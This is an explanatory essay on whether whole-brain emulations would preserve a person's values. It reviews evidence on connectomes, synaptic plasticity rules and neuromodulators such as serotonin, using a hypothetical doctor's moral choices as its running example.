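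A database of models can't show by itself that real animals are built this way. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined that inference in *Models wagging the dog*, using their own experiments and models. Evidence from living crabs and lobsters makes it more plausible that real animals are built this way. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* reports that the rhythm is extremely consistent from animal to animal at moderate temperatures and diverges at extreme ones, so heat can expose differences hidden at normal temperatures. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* describes similar variation in how animals respond to heat and acidity. Researchers attribute this variation to differences between animals in how readily ions flow through the membranes of the same neurons.

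The normal range can be broad. In *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, circuits from two crab species kept a regular rhythm over a range of about 30°C and stopped when it got hotter or colder than that. Someone who tested them only within that range might conclude that they were interchangeable. Similarly, an upload of the doctor could match her on a quiet ward without sharing the parameters that matter in an emergency.

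*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 pyloric models that had different parameters but similar outputs. The rhythm withstood changes to synaptic conductances better than changes to the neurons' own membrane conductances. A connectome gives some indication of synaptic strength, since it counts the synapses, but almost none of membrane properties. If other circuits resemble this one, a connectome is least informative about the parameters an emulation must set most precisely.

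All of these circuits produce a rhythm, and none of them makes a choice. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* comes closest to modelling one. It simulates the fly's internal compass, a circuit in which a moving patch of activity tracks the fly's heading. The modellers kept the wiring fixed, added random noise to the synapse strengths with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and sorted the resulting activity into 15 patterns. In three, the circuit was almost silent, and in five it had seizures. Two patterns had all the key properties that experimenters had seen in real flies, and they differed mainly in which of two competing visual bars the activity settled on.

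The silent and seizing circuits support Byrnes's intuition that errors mostly break things. But both realistic circuits worked, and they made different selections despite having the same wiring. Shiu and colleagues' model seemed much less sensitive to synapse strength. Even when they made inhibition 50 per cent weaker or stronger relative to excitation, the model's accuracy fell only from 91 to 88 or 89 per cent. But they changed all synapses of a kind by the same factor, while the compass modellers added separate random noise to each synapse's strength. An upload would probably have both kinds of error.

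### Using a few recordings to settle the rest

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how far a connectome determines what a network does. They used two artificial networks, a "teacher" that represents the real brain and a "student" that represents the model. Both have the same connections, but the student starts with different neuron and synapse properties, as a model built from a connectome alone would. They then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

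The connectome was often not enough to reproduce the teacher's activity, since students with the right wiring could perform the teacher's task with different internal activity. But when the researchers also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity matched the teacher's, even in neurons that had not been recorded. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most useful to record, according to the summary of a talk on the work at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024).

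This is encouraging for uploads, since a student without the correct wiring would have far more ways to go wrong. But even one in a thousand neurons in a human brain would be 86 million cells, far more than anyone can record today, though the required fraction might turn out to be much smaller. The student could also copy its teacher exactly once it had the right parameter values, but if a real brain relies on signals that the model has no term for, a recording can reveal the mismatch without supplying the missing term. And recordings constrain only what they sample, so recordings from neurons A and B on quiet days would leave their thresholds undetermined.

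Modellers can also fill the gaps by assuming they know what a circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system from the connectome and chose the unknown parameters so that the model could do the visual task. The model predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier studies, according to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the strategy is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as is usual in brains.

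This works for motion vision because we know what the circuit has to do. For whatever part of the doctor's brain weighs one patient against another, we could specify the task only by describing her values, and an upload was supposed to make that description unnecessary.

### A fitted model that did generalize

The best evidence against worrying about fitted models comes from the mouse visual cortex. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to predict how neurons would respond to videos, using no information about wiring. They recorded about 66,000 neurons in eight mice while showing them natural videos, for more than 900 minutes in total. They trained a shared part of the network, the core, on data from all eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.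 These parts modeled the mouse's view of the screen, its behavioral state (measured by running and pupil size), and how each neuron's response depended on the core's output.

The researchers tested the network on kinds of images that were not in its training data, including drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving dots and patterned noise. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for how much the neurons' own responses vary, so that a perfect model would score 1. This adjustment serves much the same purpose as the noise floor for choices. After 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video, the network's median score across neurons was above 0.55 on the striped patches. A network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. For neurons that strongly preferred lines at a certain angle,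 about 11 per cent of the total, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

A wholly fitted model can make good predictions outside its tested range, and more varied data helped, as it did for the CoinRun agent. The numbers learned for each neuron also predicted its anatomical type 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance, although the model had not been given the types. If fitting can recover this much from recordings alone, a model that also had the correct wiring might do considerably better.

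Although the images were new to the mice, a striped patch reaches the visual cortex through the same cells, and presumably in the same chemical conditions, as a natural video does. An intervention inside the brain is a harder test. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings without such interventions, then tested whether they could predict the effects of switching neurons on or off with light. The usual generic networks did poorly. Adding biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons and realistic spikes, improved the predictions, though only some of the additions helped.

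The doctor's ventilator case may be like the striped patches, a new situation that leaves her neurons working under familiar conditions. Two nights without sleep would be more like the intervention with light, because they would change the conditions inside her brain. Wang and colleagues' model included the mouse's alertness, and removing that part lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 per cent. But that result is weak evidence about states more extreme than those of a mouse looking at a screen. Wang and colleagues describe the model as covering parts of the visual system during passive viewing.

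The shared core raises another problem for an upload. Wang and colleagues made good predictions with little data from each mouse because mice see in much the same way. An upload built like this would take most of its parameters from people other than the doctor. That would probably work well for her vision, but her judgements about ventilators may depend more on what is unusual about her, and the shared parameters could shift them towards what most people would do.

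### From a fly's feeding to a person's choices

Nobody has run a test like Shiu and colleagues' on a person, so any claim about human values at this level is an inference, and a weaker one than the fly results might suggest. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and drives function in flies, whereas learning drives much of the function of mammalian cortex. A fly's response to sugar is largely there in the wiring when it hatches, but the doctor learned her views about fairness from her parents, her training and her patients, and some of that learning probably changed the strength of her synapses without changing their number.

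A human upload made from synapse counts and borrowed parameters, if it ran at all, might therefore inherit the traits people share more reliably than those particular to one person. Pulling a hand away from a flame, like a fly's grooming, links a clear input to a clear output through a circuit that evolution built. The wiring might even be enough to reproduce some broad dispositions that count as values, such as a dislike of pain or an interest in other people's faces, if human brains develop the relevant connections without much learning. This would make the upload recognisably human, which is an advantage over an AI whose motives nobody can predict, but a hospital still would not know whether the upload would choose the mother or the man.

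Each run of the fly model also covered only one second, which is more than enough time for a fly to taste sugar and respond. The doctor might take ten minutes to decide about the ventilator, and her brain would keep generating its own activity throughout, even if nothing new happened on the ward. A network that falls silent without stimulation cannot think a problem over. Modellers could add background activity, but they would have to fit it to data that the connectome mostly doesn't provide.

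More recordings could supply some of the information missing from the wiring diagram, but they would have to be taken from the doctor herself while she was alive. Neurons A and B have the same wiring and the same spikes, and can be told apart only when the chemistry around them changes. To learn how the doctor's neurons behave in an emergency, technicians would have to record them when she was frightened or exhausted, or find another way to measure the thresholds of individual cells.

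## Synaptic strengths and the rules that change them

The fly model gave every synapse the same strength, and a human upload built that way would lose whatever the original person had learned through changes in strength alone. The doctor's upload needs the strength of each synapse on the day of the scan and a plasticity rule that changes those strengths as her brain would have.

### What makes a synapse strong

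Neurons package their neurotransmitter in tiny bubbles called vesicles. When a spike arrives, each release site at the synapse either lets a vesicle go or fails to. On average, the receiving neuron's voltage changes by

strength = n × p × q,

where n is the number of release sites, p is the probability that a site releases its vesicle, and q is the voltage change that one vesicle causes. The size of q depends mainly on the receptors, which are proteins in the receiving neuron's membrane that bind the neurotransmitter and respond to it.

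Synapses with the same average strength can behave differently. Suppose synapses C and D have one release site each. C releases its vesicle in response to 20 per cent of spikes, causing a change of 0.6 millivolts. D releases its vesicle in response to 60 per cent of spikes, causing a change of 0.2 millivolts. Both have an average strength of 0.12 millivolts. If a second spike arrives before either site has reloaded, C still has its vesicle 80 per cent of the time, so its average response is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.1 millivolts. D still has its vesicle only 40 per cent of the time, so its average response is about 0.05 millivolts. If the doctor's neurons fire in faster bursts when she is frightened, an upload that contained only average strengths would get her synapses' responses wrong at those moments. The blog post *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015)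 compares using a single fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

An electron microscope shows how large a synapse is, and larger synapses tend to be stronger because they have room for more receptors. But two synapses of the same size can differ in strength, and the image does not show p or the kinds of receptor present. The kind of receptor affects more than strength. Some receptors open a channel, which has a local and immediate effect, while others start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Byrnes points out in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that such a chain can have almost any effect over almost any period, including changing the neuron's plasticity rules.

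David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thinks much of what a person learns, at least for memories rather than skills, is stored in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses. He therefore doubts Seung's view that a neuron's shape reveals its type and its type determines how its synapses behave. Dalrymple (2023), in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*, suggested using expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies to see the receptors, and AI to fill in parameters from the images. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, he put the chance of membrane proteins blocking the project at about 70 per cent. He says the most likely failure is that technicians won't be able to label enough kinds of protein at once. They could repeatedly wash out one set of labels and apply another, if the sample survives the washing. They could also try to build multicoloured labels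 that work like barcodes, though he says chemistry is his weakness and he isn't sure how plausible this is.

Davidad concedes that synapse size and cell type may predict receptor densities well enough, which would save a lot of money. Rough estimates in the dialogue put the microscopes needed for expansion microscopy of one human brain at about $120 billion, against $3 billion for X-ray machines, which can measure a synapse's size but can distinguish very few kinds of protein. Technicians would still have to label receptors in samples from every brain area to learn how size and shape relate to receptors, but they could then apply that relationship everywhere else. Davidad says researchers need to see the receptor densities before they can test whether this works.

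A translation of this kind is a learned approximation, and what it loses depends on why synapses differ from the average strength for their size. Suppose synapses of a certain size average 0.12 millivolts but range from 0.08 to 0.16. The translation would give all of them 0.12. If the differences are random, they mostly cancel across the thousands of inputs a neuron receives. But if the doctor's experience with bereaved families had raised one group of synapses to 0.16 without enlarging them, their input would be a quarter weaker after translation, and the upload would lose a part of her that the scan was meant to preserve.

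### What neuroscientists believe about memory

Most neuroscientists think that lasting memories depend on synapses. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. A widely cited 2016 review had claimed a clear consensus that memories are stored in specific assemblies of synapses.

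To test that claim, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024. They emailed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 33 of the 273 who could be reached replied (12 per cent). They also emailed people with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7 per cent). These response rates are low, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. About three quarters of the respondents finished the survey.

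On the main question, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on lasting changes in how neurons are connected and how strong their synapses are, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". This doesn't mean they thought a connectome alone would be enough. The strength of a synapse is largely a matter of molecules, so someone could agree with the statement and still think a scan has to capture receptors. In fact, a majority said that reading a memory from a scan would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

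The respondents agreed much less about whether a snapshot is enough. While 45.6 per cent agreed that a static map of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, could in theory reveal at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, 32.1 per cent disagreed. Respondents also estimated the probability that a brain preserved by an existing method, which uses chemical fixatives and cold, would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but few people may have held that view, because the answers seemed to cluster around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among the engram researchers and 50 per cent in the conference sample, a difference that could be due to chance.

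For uploads, the most useful survey answers are about emulations that reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. Respondents gave a median probability of 40 per cent that such an emulation could in theory be built from the animal's preserved brain and recordings of activity from other members of its species. The median was 62 per cent if recordings from the same animal were also available. Respondents apparently suspect that the preserved brain lacks some information about the individual.

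These are opinions, and some respondents called their own "wild speculation". The survey also didn't distinguish between memories of events and learned skills or habits, and it had no questions about values. The doctor's sense of how much a patient's children should count may be more like a habit than a memory of a maze. A scan might preserve her memories of every family she had met but not how those meetings changed her judgement, or the reverse.

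### Three speeds of change

Synapses change over very different periods.

| Kind of change | Timescale | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | Milliseconds to tens of seconds | Recent spikes use up vesicles or make release more likely |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours to take hold, and up to years to fade | The synapse gains or loses receptors and may grow or shrink |
| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | New synapses form and old ones disappear |

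The usual starting point for long-term plasticity is an idea from 1949. As Poo, in *What is memory?*, recounts, Donald Hebb proposed that a memory resides in a group of cells whose connections grew stronger because the cells were active together. In its simplest form, the rule is

Δw = η × a × b,

where Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, a and b are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is the learning rate. Real rules also need a way to weaken synapses, and often a term for whichever neuromodulators are present.

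A living synapse also needs upkeep to maintain its strength, because its proteins break down and the cell replaces them. PsyPost's *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* describes evidence that a protein called KIBRA attaches to synapses that were active during learning and helps hold in place an enzyme that strengthens them. A number stored in a computer doesn't need this upkeep, so a model that ignored the process might preserve memories that the original would have lost.

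### Uploads with frozen synapses

If the doctor's upload keeps each synapse at its strength on the day of the scan, it has no long-term or structural change. For the first minute, hardly anything is missing, because long-term changes in her own brain would barely have begun. The upload can use her existing connections to understand a question about ventilators, recall earlier patients and answer. It can remember the start of a sentence while hearing the end, since neurons can briefly hold information by continuing to fire. An interviewer who asked ten separate questions could easily conclude that the doctor was intact.

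Then a family tells the upload about a father who died waiting for treatment. The upload is moved, and says that from now on it will give more weight to patients with children. It may do so during the conversation. But its synapses haven't changed, so once the neural activity from the conversation dies down, it goes back to its old values. The next morning it gives the answer it would have given before it met the family. A new value has to last longer than the thought that produced it, and this upload can't store one, so it can't meet the standard that its values should change as the original's do.

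The davidad dialogue's list of open questions mentions that such an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories of events after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. But H.M. could still learn skills, whereas a fully frozen upload would not improve at anything. With practice, he got better at tracing shapes in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising, because synapses elsewhere in his brain still changed.

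The emulation's makers could give it a diary. Each morning it would read that it had met the family and decided to care more about dependants, and a decision like that may be simple enough to follow from a note. But the doctor's winter with bereaved families would also have changed what she noticed and what made her uneasy, and she could not write most of that down.

The one advantage of freezing the synaptic strengths is that the upload cannot drift. People who wanted only its answer to a single question could restart it from its scanned state each time and discard the run afterwards.

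### When cause and effect are hours apart

Adding plasticity to an emulation requires knowing the rule by which synapses change, and short experiments can miss it. A destructive scan captures each synapse only once, so it cannot show how the synapse changed overnight. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but they have to supply the activity themselves, usually in bursts close together in time.

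Learned taste aversion shows what such protocols can overlook. If an animal eats something new and later becomes nauseous, it may avoid that food from then on. According to Byrnes, the aversion forms if the nausea comes a few hours after eating, but not if it comes within seconds or minutes, or after a few days. He cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, a region that processes taste. A new taste triggers two molecular processes in neurons there, which both start after 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about 3 hours and the other after about 8. Presumably the nausea causes an aversion only if it comes while they are running.

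A modeller who doesn't know this could build an emulation that can't learn the aversion. In many plasticity rules, each synapse keeps a fading record of its recent activity, and a later signal changes the synapse in proportion to what is left of the record. Suppose the modeller has tested gaps of up to a minute and chosen a record that fades with a time constant of 20 seconds. After four hours, or 720 time constants, effectively nothing is left, and no learning rate, however large, would make the model avoid the food. With a time constant of four hours, 37 per cent would be left. The 20-second rule could still match every experiment in the dish. Testing the finished upload for an afternoon probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, since nobody would expect an aversion so soon.

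Byrnes admits that it would matter little if an upload failed to develop an aversion to bad oysters. But he suspects that taste aversion is one case of something broader. His example is that a concept seems easier to use if you were thinking about it three hours ago than if you last thought about it yesterday. The doctor's work also involves many delays. She may approve an operation in the morning and hear in the evening that the patient is bleeding. She can connect the two by remembering the morning, which may need no special synaptic rule. But if her unease about similar operations also grows through a slow process like the one behind taste aversion, an upload without that process would remember the case but be less wary.

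### The comparison with long-term drug use

Errors in these slow rules would arguably be the main way an upload's character went wrong. The equations for neurons' fast behaviour, over milliseconds to seconds, are well established. The brain also seems to tolerate a lot of disturbance to this behaviour, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The rules that update synapses over hours and days seem more delicate. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair memory formation. A change to one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, can affect cognitive style, and lack of sleep badly disrupts memory consolidation. So an upload with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but over time it would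 learn, feel and behave differently from its original, like a person who has taken a drug for years.

The conclusion is plausible, but most of this evidence doesn't separate slow rules from fast activity. Benzodiazepines impair memory by acting on receptors to strengthen the brain's fast inhibitory signals, which changes how neurons respond from moment to moment. COMT affects dopamine levels. SSRIs raise serotonin within hours, but patients often wait weeks to feel better, which suggests that the fast change sets off a slow one in the brain. These examples are good evidence that a small molecular difference can alter someone without making them incoherent, but much weaker evidence that modellers can approximate fast activity.

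Thinking and speaking are also the wrong things to measure when checking whether an emulation has kept the original person's values. Damage to the front of the brain can leave a person fluent and intelligent but change their choices enough for their family to notice. This suggests that an emulation with errors in its fast dynamics would still be able to hold a conversation, which makes those errors harder to find.

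The drug comparison may be too favorable to uploads in another way. The drugs people take for years have been screened, because regulators and patients reject those that cause confusion or delirium, but nobody has screened a modeller's errors like that. A patient's brain also adjusts to a drug, for example by changing its number of receptors, while an upload with a faulty plasticity rule might lack the processes it needs to compensate for its errors. Proponents of the argument acknowledge this and accept that wrong rules could push an upload into states that no biological brain enters.

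By contrast, healthy people commonly have either version of the COMT enzyme, and nobody regards those with one version as having alien values. An error as large as the difference between the two versions might make the upload differ from the doctor about as much as changing that one gene would have changed her. Whether that is tolerable depends on what people intend to use the upload for, but its mind would be far from broken.

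The same example matters for how much work each upload would take. Researchers can reasonably hope to work out the general form of the rules once and use it in every upload, with the scan supplying the details that differ between people. But if a single amino acid matters, some of the rules' parameters also differ between people, and the doctor's upload would need hers. Her genome could show which version of each protein she has. Someone would still have to calculate how each version affects learning, which nobody can do yet, or measure it in neurons grown from her cells.

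### A year of learning at slightly the wrong rate

How much a small error matters depends on what kind of error it is. The doctor described earlier approves an operation if 2 × gain − w × harm is positive, where w is her weight on harm. On the day of the scan, w is 1.6. Suppose she has 400 cases a year that change w. Each operation that goes badly raises w by 0.5 per cent, and each refusal that harms the patient lowers it by 0.5 per cent. In a balanced year she has 200 of each, and in a hard year she has 220 bad operations and 180 harmful refusals.

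Upload E learns 10 per cent too fast from everything, so w moves by 0.55 per cent each time. Upload F makes the same error only when w rises, perhaps because its makers measured synaptic strengthening less accurately than weakening.

| | w after a balanced year | w after a hard year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| Upload E (too fast in both directions) | 1.59 | 1.98 |
| Upload F (too fast only when w rises) | 1.76 | 2.17 |

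E stays close to the doctor, because its mistakes in opposite directions cancel and only the imbalance in its experience is exaggerated. F's error adds up with every case. After the first week of a balanced year, F has a w of 1.603 and the doctor 1.600, a difference no interview could detect. If the cases come evenly, after about five months F starts refusing an operation with a gain of 5 and a harm of 6, which the doctor still approves at the end of the year. The weight F gives to harm grows by about 10 per cent a year relative to hers, and after five years it is 64 per cent higher. An upload running at 100 times normal speed would get through those five years in 18 days.

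For a question like this one, a modeller needs the right balance between strengthening and weakening more than the exact learning rate. An experiment that measured strengthening and weakening each to within 10 per cent could not rule out upload F.

The example leaves out anything that would moderate the doctor's views, such as colleagues, who usually tell someone when she has become much more cautious than they are. Suppose that for every two cases, talking to colleagues closes 1 per cent of the gap between her view and theirs, and that the same is true of F. If F works among the same colleagues, the difference between the doctor and F then levels off at about 5 per cent. This is a good reason to think that real drift would be slower than the table implies, as long as the upload still learns from other people roughly as she does.

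It also depends on who the colleagues are. A team of uploaded researchers running at high speed would mostly talk to each other, because everyone else would be too slow. If their makers used the same plasticity rule for all of them, they would all drift the same way and still agree with each other.

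## Neuromodulators and changes in moral choice

The neuromodulators around a synapse help determine whether it changes after an experience. They also affect how strongly a neuron responds to incoming spikes, so an upload with the right synapses and the right plasticity rule could still make different choices than the original person would if its neuromodulators were wrong. Researchers can study this kind of error in living people because some common drugs change the level of a single neuromodulator without changing the wiring.

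### How a neuromodulator works

A neurotransmitter usually acts only at its own synapse and disappears within milliseconds. Cells often release a neuromodulator into the surrounding fluid instead, and it drifts to any nearby cell with a receptor for it, whether or not the two cells share a synapse. Neuroscientists call this volume transmission. Most of the receptors are metabotropic, meaning they start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Among other things, these reactions can change how much the cell makes of its own neuropeptides (signalling molecules built like very short proteins).

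Suppose a neuron fires at a rate of

r = G × (I − θ)

spikes a second, where I is its input in millivolts, θ is the threshold that the input has to exceed, and G is the neuron's gain, or how steeply its firing rises with its input. If G is 2 and θ is 5, inputs of 10 and 12 millivolts produce 10 and 14 spikes a second. A neuromodulator might make the cell more excitable by lowering θ to 3. The rates are then 14 and 18, so the cell fires more, but the difference between the two inputs is still 4. If the neuromodulator doubles the gain instead, the rates are 20 and 28, and the difference is 8. If the two inputs represent the claims of two patients, higher gain could turn a slight preference into a firm one.

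A neuromodulator can also control learning. A simple way to express this is to add a term to Hebb's rule,

Δw = η × m × a × b,

where m is the level of the neuromodulator. When m is zero, two neurons can be active together all day without changing the synapse between them.

A connectome records very little about neuromodulation. It doesn't show a cell's receptors, and because it maps contacts between cells, it misses chemicals that drift from one cell to another without one. Neuromodulator levels also change from hour to hour, so even a scan that measured them would capture only one moment. Recordings from living animals don't yet supply the missing information. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides at scale is harder than recording neurons, and that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation.

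### Wiring and measured influence in the worm

The roundworm's connectome has been fully mapped, so the animal is well suited to checking how much a wiring diagram leaves out. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and recorded the responses of the others with calcium imaging. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the measured pairs (6 per cent), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by whatever route the signal took.

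They then ran the same experiment in a model built from the connectome, which followed signals along every path through the wiring. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. Across all pairs, however, the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time (R² was below 0, where 1 is a perfect fit). Many pairs joined directly by a synapse showed no influence. The researchers next fitted the strength and sign of each existing connection to the data, without adding new connections. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that wrong synaptic strengths were only part of the problem.

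Some of the missing influence travelled outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene unc-31, which cells need in order to release neuropeptides and neuromodulators such as serotonin normally. The mutants' signals agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and judging by the wiring, three types of neuron should not have responded to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons showed an influence in normal worms but not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second.

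Chemistry can also reverse the effect of a connection. The neuron AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also signals with a neuropeptide. A modeller who knew only about the synapse and the glutamate would wrongly predict that AFD inhibits AIY.

The problem may be less severe for people than for the worm. The worm is about a millimetre long, so a neuropeptide can drift across much of its head. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger brain might limit the speed, strength and reach of such signals. Their worms also carried so many added genes that they crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed. Some of the model's assumptions, such as those about timing, may also be wrong, but RID's influence on neurons it barely connects to does not depend on the model.

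Researchers can map some of this signalling separately. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on which of the worm's cells make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. The resulting draft network is dense, and several of its hubs are little-studied neurons. The atlas gives some support to this method, since a type of neuron that gene-expression data had marked as a hub appeared often among the 53 pairs. A similar map of the doctor's brain would require labels for a great many molecules. It would show which of her cells could respond to a neuropeptide, but not how much of it was present while she chose between two patients.

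A measured map of how neurons respond when others are stimulated is also a more demanding test for a model than a recording of ordinary activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates its simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map like Randi and colleagues'. Testing a human upload this way would require stimulating individual neurons throughout the original person's living brain, which nobody can do.

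### Bursts that wiring did not explain

When young mammals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes how researchers could not explain this reflex by the neurons' wiring for years, drawing on a book by Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem. The bursts are regular even though the suckling is irregular, which had looked like the work of a sophisticated network. But no synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells, so researchers had to find out what else could synchronise them.

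That took about twenty years. In a 2008 computer model that reproduces the bursts, the cells release oxytocin and endocannabinoids (the brain's own cannabis-like molecules) from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals then spread through the surrounding fluid to neighbouring cells.

An emulation that modeled only synapses would presumably contain all the oxytocin neurons, and they would fire, but never in a burst. Leng's group knew what their model had to do because milk flow is easy to see, whereas a change in the doctor's sense of fairness has no such visible sign.

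### Serotonin and the price of pain

Citalopram, a widely used antidepressant, blocks the removal of serotonin after neurons release it, so the serotonin acts for longer. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) tested its effect on moral judgement in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*. The study had 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. In a double-blind design, each took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, which blocks the removal of noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine). The volunteers then judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others.

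*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that people were less likely to endorse harming one person to save many when they took citalopram than when they took atomoxetine or a placebo. The effect appeared only when the harm was personal and vivid, such as pushing someone in front of a train, and it came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. An upload with the wrong serotonin level might therefore differ from the original person a lot or a little, depending on who that person was.

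The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. On citalopram, people refused fewer offers. Siegel and Crockett say that changes in mood, in the ability to hold back a movement or in judgements about whether the offers were fair could not explain this. Asking the volunteers what counted as a fair split would not have revealed the change, because it was in how they acted on their opinion.

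Judgements about hypothetical trolley problems don't always predict what people do when the harm is real. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used electric shocks adjusted to be mildly painful for each volunteer. Volunteers made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money was always for the volunteer, but the shocks would go to the volunteer in half of the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices.

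They described each person's choices with a weight on harm, κ. Leaving out a term for loss aversion, the value of accepting a more painful option is

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent one. The full model correctly predicted about 84 per cent of the choices. In the citalopram experiment, 43 people took a single dose and 46 took a placebo. The researchers used κ to calculate how much money, on average, people in each group would give up to prevent one shock.

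| Who receives the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The person choosing | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Over the session, people on citalopram gave themselves about 30 fewer shocks and the stranger about 35 fewer. At these average prices, someone would refuse 30p for each extra shock to a stranger and accept £1, with or without the drug. The drug would change the choice only for offers between 44p and 73p. A tester who used only easy cases would miss this effect, as with the doctor's upload in the stress example.

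Citalopram did not change people's pain thresholds, loss aversion or overall response times. People on the drug reported feeling somewhat more troubled and feeble, but none of the 16 feelings measured differed reliably after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the effect on harm remained when they controlled for mood. A change in how readily people pressed the key could not explain the effect either. The volunteers couldn't tell whether they had taken the drug. The one clear but subtle difference in how people decided was that citalopram weakened their usual tendency to choose faster when one option was much better for them.

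In a parallel experiment, 43 people took levodopa, which raises dopamine, and 43 took a placebo. In the placebo groups, people would give up about 10p more to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. On levodopa that difference was no longer detectable, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks than the placebo group did. Levodopa also left pain thresholds, mood, loss aversion and overall response times unchanged. The levodopa result is weaker than the citalopram result. The reduction in the difference was only just significant (p = 0.040), and a direct test found no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on it (p = 0.152).

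Crockett led both citalopram experiments, and the second does not replicate the first because they measured different things. Siegel and Crockett review other studies with similar results. After two weeks on citalopram, people behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and temporarily lowering serotonin made people less cooperative in that game and more likely to refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game. An analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500 people, found that lower serotonin was reliably associated with more aggression, but it could not explain why the results varied so much between studies.

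Later experiments extend the findings but are not direct replications. In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, researchers gave people citalopram or a placebo for a week, then asked them why other players had split money fairly or unfairly. This tests beliefs about other people's motives, and a change in those beliefs can change someone's choices even if her own values stay the same. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports a 180-person experiment in which oxytocin, given through the nose, increased guilt and shame and made people less willing to harm one person to save others. Vasopressin, a closely related peptide, did not reduce willingness to harm.

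The theory has changed more than the direction of the results. In 2013, Siegel and Crockett proposed that serotonin increases the value people place on what happens to others. Two years later, Crockett and colleagues found that citalopram raised the price people put on avoiding their own pain about as much as the price they put on avoiding a stranger's, and suggested that serotonin generally affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones. If modellers had built the earlier theory into an upload, extra serotonin would have made it more reluctant to harm others but no more reluctant to suffer pain itself.

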